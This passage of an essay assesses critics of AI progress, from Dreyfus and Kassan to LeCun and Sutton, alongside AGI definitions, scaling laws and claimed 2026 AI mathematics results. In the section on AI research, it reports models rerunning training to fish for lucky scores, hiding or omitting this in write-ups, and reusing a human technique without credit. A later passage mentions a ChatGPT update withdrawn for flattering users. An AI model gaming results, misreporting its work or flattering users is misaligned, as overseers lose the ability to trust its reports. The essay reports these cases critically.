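One assumption Mitchell criticizes is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that success at any task brings machines closer to success at all of them. This is the first-step fallacy again. IBM described Watson, its quiz-show program, as "a first step into cognitive systems", but Watson didn't lead to a general-purpose machine. Mitchell's objection to calling GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a step toward general intelligence looks weaker now, because its far more capable successors share its basic design.

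People also tend to assume that whatever is easy for them is easy for a machine. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. But a driver can see in less than a second that a man stepping off the curb hasn't noticed the bus, and that is hard for a machine. It is no safer to assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Researchers at DeepMind called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is much harder for a computer. Hans Moravec argued that people see and move too well to notice how difficult these things are, because the abilities evolved over a billion years.

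The third fallacy concerns names. In the same 1976 paper that placed AI on the border of crackpottery, Drew McDermott criticized researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He said they were assuming what they needed to show, and might fool themselves as well as others. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", and Mitchell finds them in the titles of tests too. After programs outscored people on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", one headline said that Microsoft's model had outperformed humans at understanding language. Some programs had done well by finding shortcuts. For instance, if most of the statements containing "not" in a true-or-false test are false, a program can score well just by looking for that word.

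Finally, Mitchell criticizes the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that human-level understanding of documents would probably take trillions of connections, as in the brain, and that "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell cites evidence that people think with the help of their bodies and emotions, and that many abstract ideas grow out of physical ones, as when someone "grasps" a point. But this evidence is about people, and it doesn't show that a machine has to do the same job in the same way. Deep Blue, for example, succeeded at chess without physically handling the pieces.

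These fallacies are good reasons to distrust forecasts that depend on them, but they don't show that AI needs a theory of intelligence before it can succeed. Mitchell argues more convincingly that without such a theory, researchers have trouble telling what counts as progress.

### What counts as general intelligence?

A program that only traded shares but earned $100 billion would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a profit-based standard that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered. It would fail the standard OpenAI published in 2018, which requires a machine to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that much of the apparent dispute about when AGI will arrive is really about what the term means.

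Psychologists have measured human intelligence for over a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using that work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, is an exception. It defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The group includes Marcus, one of the field's best-known skeptics. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which most modern intelligence tests draw, and gave each one 10 points.

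| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which means it couldn't keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a total score can hide such a weakness, and that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

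The total also depends on the weights. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57 to 44. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalize uneven abilities. One is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, which gives GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the psychological approach with using a theory that wasn't designed to judge AI, but notes that people still had to choose how to adapt and weight the tests.

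Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should pursue many specific goals instead of AGI. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. A shared word gives people the illusion that they agree, and a vague goal lets researchers count almost any result as support for it. Researchers also present choices about which abilities matter as purely technical, put off deciding what a "general" tool is for, and adopt goals because of luck or money. Finally, the discussion leaves out other disciplines and communities.

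A field can advance without a precise definition of its goal. Doctors have never agreed on an exact definition of health, but they have made enormous progress by measuring fevers, infections and deaths. The advice to define a goal precisely is still sensible for anyone designing an experiment.

An exact definition of intelligence does exist. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter imagined testing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate. They defined its intelligence as a sum over all of them:

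intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Doing well in one simple environment counts as much as doing well in many complicated ones, but a high score still requires success in a wide variety of environments.

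Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program in every case. Hutter had also described the agent that would get the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. So researchers can have an exact theory of intelligence and still not know what to build.

### Kassan's sum

Kassan used arithmetic to argue that building a brain was hopeless. The human cortex has about a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A program with only one line of code for each synapse would be 25 million times as large as Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million lines. Kassan put the chance of completing such a project at "effectively zero".

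He also estimated how many errors it would contain. Software engineers measure programs in function points, each worth about 125 lines, and the lowest error rate observed was about 2.5 per function point. At that rate, a thousand trillion lines, or 8 trillion function points, would contain 20 trillion errors.

These sums are correct, but they count handwritten lines of code, and a neural network doesn't need a separate line for each connection. The same few lines handle every connection, and training sets the weights, so a programmer can write the core of a model like Llama 3.1 in a few hundred lines. By Kassan's rule, that model's 405 billion weights would require a program ten thousand times the size of Windows, with about 8 billion errors.

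Kassan recognized that the program might be relatively simple, with all the complexity in the data, but he called the distinction between program and data "unimportant". His conclusion depends on that remark. The distinction matters because people have to write and correct a program line by line, while a computer can adjust billions of weights automatically.

The calculation also assumes that human-level AI has to be a copy of the brain. Kassan's other figures are a bigger problem for anyone who does want to make a copy. He estimated that describing one synapse takes at least ten thousand numbers, so describing the cortex would take ten million trillion, and someone would have to measure them all. By 2006, biologists had spent some 40 years studying a tiny worm with about 300 nerve cells, but nobody had built a working computer model of its nervous system.

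Kassan also objected that nobody can test a neural network properly. A grid of 8 by 8 black or white squares can form 2⁶⁴ different pictures, and checking them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. Kassan repeated the point with a larger grid in a 2019 review of a book by Mitchell. But a program that adds two 32-bit numbers also has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and people trust it with their bank accounts. They can trust it because an engineer can read the code and prove that it adds correctly, which nobody can do for a large network. The objection is therefore a reason to be careful about where people use neural networks, not a reason to think the networks can't work.

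### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) claimed that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and therefore no program that implements one. Since an AGI would have to be able to hold a conversation, they concluded that there can be no AGI.

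Their 2022 book extended this argument to the whole mind. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a recent statement of the case, contrasts "logic systems", whose behavior can be captured by equations, with complex systems such as the brain. A complex system keeps evolving, its parts affect one another, and its behavior depends on context. It also isn't ergodic, which roughly means that averages over its past needn't apply to its future. Many rolls of a die show what to expect from later rolls, but a couple's first thousand conversations may be a poor guide to the next one, especially if one partner has just lost a job.

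Landgrebe and Smith conclude that mathematicians can model complex systems only partially, and that a computer can do nothing without a model. *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming this would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. It also reports both men's view that nobody can engineer a machine to rival even a crow. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), kept the same core argument.

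Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most that mathematicians don't now know how to model such systems. They offer no proof comparable to Alan Turing's, which showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They appeal instead to the opinions of great physicists, who could be wrong about the mathematics of the future.

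Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it either. Engineers also regularly build steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves give as examples of systems that nobody can fully analyze.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a program that imitates the mind to a weather forecast, which captures the weather only in part. They may be right, but a program that captures only part of what an accountant does might still be able to keep the accounts.

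Conversation is the worst example for Landgrebe and Smith's case. They wrote in their book that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared about three months later. They can reply that chatbots still make mistakes in some conversations, but people also make mistakes in some conversations.

### Is human-like behavior too hard to learn?

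Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, which Landgrebe and Smith do not. In the proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person. The program only has to choose human-like behavior slightly more often than chance, and Ingenia only has to succeed some of the time.

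Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time and data required become astronomical as the situations get more complicated. They reason by contradiction:

1. Take some data that either a short program can predict perfectly or no short program can predict noticeably better than by guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved in 2022 that it is intractable to tell which.
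2. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behavior from examples.
3. Run that method on Hirahara's data several times, and test the resulting programs on new samples.
4. If the best one clearly beats guessing, the data is predictable. If none does, it isn't. Ingenia's method would thus quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution, so there can be no such method.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human only until someone tests it rigorously.

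Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the second step and the third. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behavior. Hirahara's data can be almost anything, including patterns that no person would produce, so a method that works on human behavior might well fail on it.

Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong by replacing "human behavior" in the proof with "labels for the pictures in ImageNet", the collection used in the 2012 image-recognition contest. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label those pictures, which neural networks learned to do years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones.

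Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether machines can learn human-like behavior. Repairing the impossibility proof would first require an exact mathematical description of how people behave. That would be close to the theory of intelligence that critics say nobody has, so proving AI impossible this way may need such a theory more than building AI does.

Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that behave like people, which human-level AI doesn't have to do. A chess program, for example, can beat every grandmaster by playing moves that none of them would consider.

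### Alchemy and steam engines

Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in 1965, and some people inside the field later adopted the comparison. Terry Winograd wrote in 1977 that AI researchers were at the stage of "pouring together different combinations of substances and seeing what happens". He meant this partly as encouragement, since the alchemists' experience had supplied the data for chemistry.

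The best-known argument over whether AI needs a theory took place in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize at the main conference on neural networks for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. Alchemy had worked, he said, and had contributed to metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but alchemists had believed that they could turn lead into gold. He said engineers were adjusting networks by trial and error without knowing why one version learned and another didn't. Rahimi thought this was fine for a photo-sharing service but not for systems used in health care or public debate.

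Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied online that Rahimi was wrong. He wrote that in the history of technology, "engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave the steam engine as one example. He thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, largely for lack of theoretical guarantees, even though the networks worked.

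The history of the steam engine supports LeCun on the order of events. By 1712, Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine. Around 1770, John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, changed one part at a time, and used the results to roughly double the efficiency of Newcomen's design. Sadi Carnot didn't publish the beginnings of a theory until 1824. He showed that an engine's operating temperatures limit its efficiency, which Smeaton might never have learned from testing engines. By the modern formula, an engine that uses steam at 100°C and releases its waste heat at 20°C can turn at most 21 percent of the heat into work, however well it is built.

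But engineers can't always build a technology before scientists understand it. Nobody could have developed a nuclear reactor by gradually improving a coal stove. Physicists had to know about neutrons and fission before there was anything to improve. So far, AI looks more like the steam engine, because researchers already have machines that work and keep getting better. That doesn't guarantee that trial and error will produce human-level AI.

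Smeaton also had an advantage that AI researchers lack, because nobody doubted that his engines were for pumping water, and he could measure how much they raised for each bushel of coal.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and scaling laws

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning through rewards, went further than LeCun in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that trying to build a theory of thought into machines had usually held researchers back. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, they had started by programming in what people know about the subject. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computing power, eventually worked better. Sutton expected this pattern to continue because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wrote that people should build machines that can discover things instead of programming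 in what people have already discovered.

If Sutton is right, Kassan was asking for the wrong thing, because researchers need to know only how to make a machine learn, not what it will learn. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, replied within a week that human ingenuity was still needed, but in a different part of the work. For example, engineers had to design the networks that succeeded at vision so that they could recognize an object wherever it appeared in a picture.

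Researchers have also found regularities in how learning improves. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss fell smoothly as they used more computing, roughly in proportion to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore reduced the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much.

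Such curves, called scaling laws, let OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss before training finished. Companies could spend enormous sums on larger models with some idea of what they would get. But the curves describe results without explaining them, and they were easy to misread. Kaplan's group recommended using most of any extra computing power to make models larger. Two years later DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model.

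Physics has had laws of this kind. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume if the temperature stays the same. This law was useful long before anyone could explain it by the motion of molecules. But it becomes inaccurate when a gas is close to turning into a liquid, and nobody could have worked that out from Boyle's figures. Scaling laws may have a similar limit, and without a theory of why the loss falls as models grow, the only sure way to find out is to train a larger model.

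## Which of the critics' claims have survived modern AI?

In 1992 neural networks had just displaced symbolic AI as many researchers' favorite method. Hubert Dreyfus expected them to disappoint too, writing in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that the revived approach was probably "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". His prediction was wrong, since every leading AI system in 2026 is built on a neural network. But he had a good reason for it, and the problem he described still causes trouble.

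### Why Dreyfus expected networks to fail

Dreyfus thought that neural networks wouldn't generalize as people do. A network that learns from examples has to treat each new case as similar to some of the old ones, and things can be similar in endless ways. He told a story about an army project to recognize tanks hidden in a forest. The network learned to separate photographs with tanks from those without, and did well even on pictures it hadn't seen in training. But it failed when the researchers took new photographs. Eventually someone noticed that all the original tank pictures came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

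The story may be a legend, since people who have looked for the original experiment haven't found it. But networks do make this kind of mistake. In 2018 researchers reported that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays usually did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. It could identify which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another.

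Dreyfus pointed out that there is nothing wrong with detecting shadows, which are a real pattern, just not the one people wanted the network to find. A designer could build a network that could find only patterns of the intended kind, but Dreyfus argued that the intelligence would then be the designer's and would not help in a new context. He suggested that a network might need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain before it could generalize as people do.

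Engineers mostly solved the problem another way, by using far more examples and more varied ones. The weather predicts the tanks perfectly if all the photographs come from two days. With millions of photographs from every kind of day, a network that relies on shadows makes mistakes, and training corrects them. A network can still learn an accidental pattern from a large collection, as the X-rays show, but it is much more likely to learn the patterns that people care about. The network also doesn't have to be as large as a brain. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, fewer than one for every two hundred synapses that Dreyfus attributed to the brain.

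### How models got common sense from text

Douglas Lenat's team spent decades entering common-sense knowledge into Cyc by hand. Language models acquired much of the same knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. For example, a training story might say that Mary sees a dog in a shop window and presses her nose up against the glass. Early in training, the model gives "glass" a very low probability, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise it. The model is too small to memorize every sentence, so the adjustments that last are mostly those that help with many sentences, such as sentences about windows, noses and wanting things. The model can therefore learn that a nose can't pass through glass, even though people rarely write this, because many sentences they do write make sense only if it is true.

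The harder problem Dreyfus raised was relevance. He thought that rules for picking out the relevant facts would need further rules without end. Nearly all large language models replace such rules with a calculation, using a design called the transformer that Google researchers published in 2017. For each word, the network scores the other words available to it and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. If "window" scores 3 and "dog" scores 1, the usual formula compares e³ with e¹, so "window" gets 88 percent and "dog" gets 12. The network then mixes in information from each word according to its share.

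Google's researchers illustrated this with the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." When processing "it", one part of their translation network gave the largest share of attention to "animal". When they changed "tired" to "wide", the largest share went to "street". Training had set the weights that produce these scores, so nobody had to write a rule about tired animals or wide streets. A large model repeats the calculation in dozens of layers, so the results of one layer can change which words matter in the next. There is no regress, because the network never has to look up which rule to apply.

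### The councilmen and the permit

Terry Winograd, who wrote the toy-block program SHRDLU, also wrote a famous pair of sentences. In the version researchers now use, the first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared" with "advocated". "They" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The grammar is identical, so a reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations to work out who "they" refers to.

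In 2011 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test. A program couldn't pass by making jokes or changing the subject, because it had to choose one of two answers. Levesque also wanted to exclude questions that a program could answer by word association. For example, it would be a bad question to ask what "it" refers to in "The race car overtook the school bus because it was going so fast", since "fast" appears near "race car" far more often than near "school bus".

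People get about 92 percent of Levesque's questions right, and guessing gets about half. At a contest in 2016, a program needed 90 percent to reach the second round, and the best entry scored 58 percent on 60 similar questions. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 71 percent on Levesque's questions without special preparation. Later that year another language model, with extra training on tens of thousands of similar problems, reached 90 percent.

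Five researchers, including Gary Marcus and two people who had helped to organize the contest, then published a paper called "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". They accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that this showed common sense. They had some good reasons, since the questions had been online for years, so a model might have seen the answers, and some of the pairs turned out to be solvable by word association. But anyone can now invent a new pair and try it on a chatbot, and the best models rarely get one wrong. Although it was a poor way to prove that a machine thinks, Levesque's test was a good way to check whether a machine could find the right meaning without handwritten knowledge, which many people had doubted.

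### Learning by reading, and answering what people say

Lenat thought people would have to type in enough common sense before a machine could start learning by reading. Language models instead got their common sense from reading.

Language models needed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 80,000 years to read that much. Children acquire common sense from roughly a hundred million words or fewer, along with everything they see and touch. So the success of language models doesn't refute what Dreyfus said about how people learn.

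Models also still do badly at retaining what they read. A person who reads a new manual on Monday can use it on Friday. A standard chatbot can use the manual only while the text is in its context, because reading doesn't change the model's weights, so the product has to save notes or supply the text again. Dreyfus raised a version of this problem in 1992, using the 1973 oil crisis as an example. He wrote that when the world changes suddenly, a network can't detect that what it has learned no longer applies, and people have to retrain it. Models can now look up the news, which helps a great deal, but developers still have to retrain them to change what they have learned.

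The claim that machines can't converse responsively has held up much less well. Chatbots easily meet Mark Halpern's demand that a program respond to ideas and not just repeat words, and in a Turing test, most interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human. Halpern can still say that chatbots don't understand the conversations they hold.

### Can machines produce what their makers didn't know?

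Halpern based his case against thinking machines on Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. He expected believers in AI to answer with examples of computers surprising people, but he didn't think surprise showed much, since an audience would also be surprised if a magician promised to make an elephant disappear and failed.

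He was right that surprise is weak evidence, because it depends on what the audience expected. A proof of an open mathematical problem is much better evidence, because nobody knew the answer beforehand, including the people who built the machine.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which had a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), people had wondered for roughly 90 years whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. The proof shows that it can, because speeds can become infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000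 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The result is correct, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it "not without controversy". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, an important part of the idea came from people, and the proof is weaker evidence against Halpern than it looks.

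That dispute matters less now because so many other results followed. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on roughly one in eleven, each usually taking about three hours of ordinary computing.

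One of the October papers was about the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It says that a quantity called the real part is exactly 1/2 at every interesting zero. Mathematicians knew that the real part was always between 0 and 1, but could rule out little more than a narrow strip at each edge of that range. The October paper proved that it is never above 7/8. On November 20, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, proved the hypothesis itself. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement accompanied by 17 million lines of Lean code.

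djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave. Of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discussed most, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. One might suspect that the machines were mostly searching for counterexamples, which can take more patience than insight. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results by people over the previous decade.

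The machines did use ideas that came from people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of replacing a geometric shape with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer found the trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". People had supplied the trick but hadn't solved either problem with it. Much human mathematics also applies known tricks to new problems, and Sauer's comment began with the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks each.

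Halpern could correctly reply that people ordered the machine to learn and wrote the mathematics it learned from. But if "whatever we know how to order it to perform" includes solving problems that nobody knows how to solve, the phrase no longer rules anything out. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes about what mathematicians could do "if and when" they understood the new ideas in the October papers. If the machine could only repeat what people already knew, there would be no new ideas for them to understand.

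### Robots and ordinary work

The critics have done better on physical skill than on mathematics. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) recalls that AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers three years earlier, but were scoring at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the summer of 2025. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot. When The Wall Street Journal tried it, a person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it from another room, and it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

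Computers can manage some physical skills. Waymo's driverless taxis were making hundreds of thousands of paid trips a week by late 2025. But a taxi only has to steer, brake and avoid collisions. A household robot has a harder job because it has to handle many kinds of objects, and there is no store of data on touch comparable to the internet. Dreyfus's view that bodily know-how is hard to put into a computer has survived well, but his view that other kinds of intelligence depend on it has not.

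AI is also unreliable in ways that would get an employee into trouble. The research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its everyday work, including the two that lead its ranking of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Even in mathematics the benefits are uneven. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight estimates that AI makes them about 50 percent more productive at mathematics, although it can often do in minutes what would have taken them hours. dynomight finds AI good at proofs but still pretty bad at some of the other steps, and compares this to a plane that flies ten times as fast while passengers still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

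### Can AI do AI research?

Epoch AI also tested whether a model could make a discovery in machine learning from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They picked two models that had not been trained on the paper introducing the technique, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cut off their internet access. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialized AI chips and had to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method.

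Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for the slowdown, and the remaining gain seemed to come from copying older methods.

The models also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, although both acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns at all. A person would have to check everything done by an AI researcher that behaves this way, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

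Newer models did better, but the original paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique without acknowledging it, and still fell short of the original. Ideas were therefore not the only bottleneck, since the model couldn't fully carry out one it already had.

This is only one task, and a demanding one. Epoch chose an invention that had worked, and many human researchers with the same budget would have come up with nothing. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, so a model can make a thousand bad attempts and keep the good one. But in a machine-learning experiment, a useless method may look good by chance, and someone has to run it again and honestly report the worse result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar distinction between tasks with easily checked answers, where agents have been making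 progress, and the rest of research.

The gap may not last. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and expect models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. METR, another organization that tests AI systems, reached a similar view in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

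### Was Dreyfus vindicated or refuted?

Dreyfus was right about handwritten rules, his main subject. No leading AI system gets its common sense from facts and rules that people typed in. Most AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s thought he was wrong about this, and he deserves a lot of credit.

In 1992 he went further and said that all work in AI faced a dilemma. Researchers could try to write down everything people understand just by being human, which he considered hopeless. Or they could build a machine that learned for itself, but it would have to share enough human concerns and structure to generalize as people do, which seemed to him at least as unlikely. Language models escaped the dilemma in a way he didn't consider, by learning from text written by people with bodies and human needs, though the models themselves have neither.

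Dreyfus was wrong that the machine itself would need a body. Human bodies were still essential, as a defender of his could point out, because models learn from text written by people with physical experience of the world. That may explain why models do best on things that people write about.

He also raised a good objection to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. Games have scores, but he pointed out that nobody has a rule for how satisfying each possible action would be in everyday life. Developers found a way to do without one. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second network to predict the choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward. The method works, though not perfectly. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users so much, which models can easily learn to do when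 rewards are based on what people like.

In 1992, Dreyfus was pessimistic about both Cyc and neural networks. He was right about Cyc but wrong about neural networks, which mattered much more.

### Researchers who want to replace language models

Some well-known researchers think language models won't lead to human-level AI, and each favors a different replacement. In the past, researchers announced a new method after the old one had stalled, but these critics recommend leaving a method that is still advancing quickly.

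Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world. In a 2022 interview he said that if someone pushes a table, the object on top moves with it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this because nobody writes it down. Chatbots soon predicted this correctly. They may have learned the answer from the published interview, but they also do well on new variations, so LeCun seems to have underestimated how much physics people mention incidentally in their writing.

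He also argues that if each token has a small chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of staying on course. With e at 0.1 percent, a 1,000-token answer would stay on course 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a model can never notice an error and go back. Models now routinely notice errors and go back, and the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis ran to 199 pages.

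LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which learns mainly from video to predict what will happen next. It predicts a simplified description of the scene instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of each leaf. In 2025 his group at Meta trained one on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot data. Robot arms using it could pick up unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms and put them where they belonged in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. This result is promising for the skills that language models lack. LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea at a company he founded, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

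Richard Sutton objects to learning from text at all, although many people had seen language models as the best confirmation of his essay "The Bitter Lesson", since they rely on general methods and enormous computing power. In a September 2025 interview, he said that language models learn to imitate what people say, not to find out what happens when they act. He wants machines that have goals and keep learning from the results of their own actions, as animals do. Developers have already adopted part of this approach by using reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers. But they haven't built a model that keeps learning on the job, which is still one of the most obvious differences between a chatbot and an employee.

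Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols of the older tradition. In July 2025 he argued that models that write and run code had "accidentally vindicated" this view, and in 2026 he said much the same about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He has a point, since a purely symbolic proof checker like Lean has become very useful to mathematicians working with AI. But in these combinations the network produces the ideas and the symbolic program checks them, a much smaller role for symbols than Newell and Simon had planned.

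In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They answered before the mathematical results of 2026, which might have changed some minds. It also isn't clear that "scaling up current approaches" describes what developers did next. They made the models larger, but they also relied much more on reinforcement learning, gave the models tools and set thousands of them to work on one problem. If such a system eventually reaches human-level AI, the 76 percent could still argue that scaling alone wasn't enough.

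## Should the record of failed forecasts lower trust in today's?

The famous failed forecasts came from a handful of people, and critics quote them because they failed. Surveys and larger collections of forecasts give a better idea of what experts in general expected and how often they were wrong.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI when machines would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. (The total is 101 because of rounding.) Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were.

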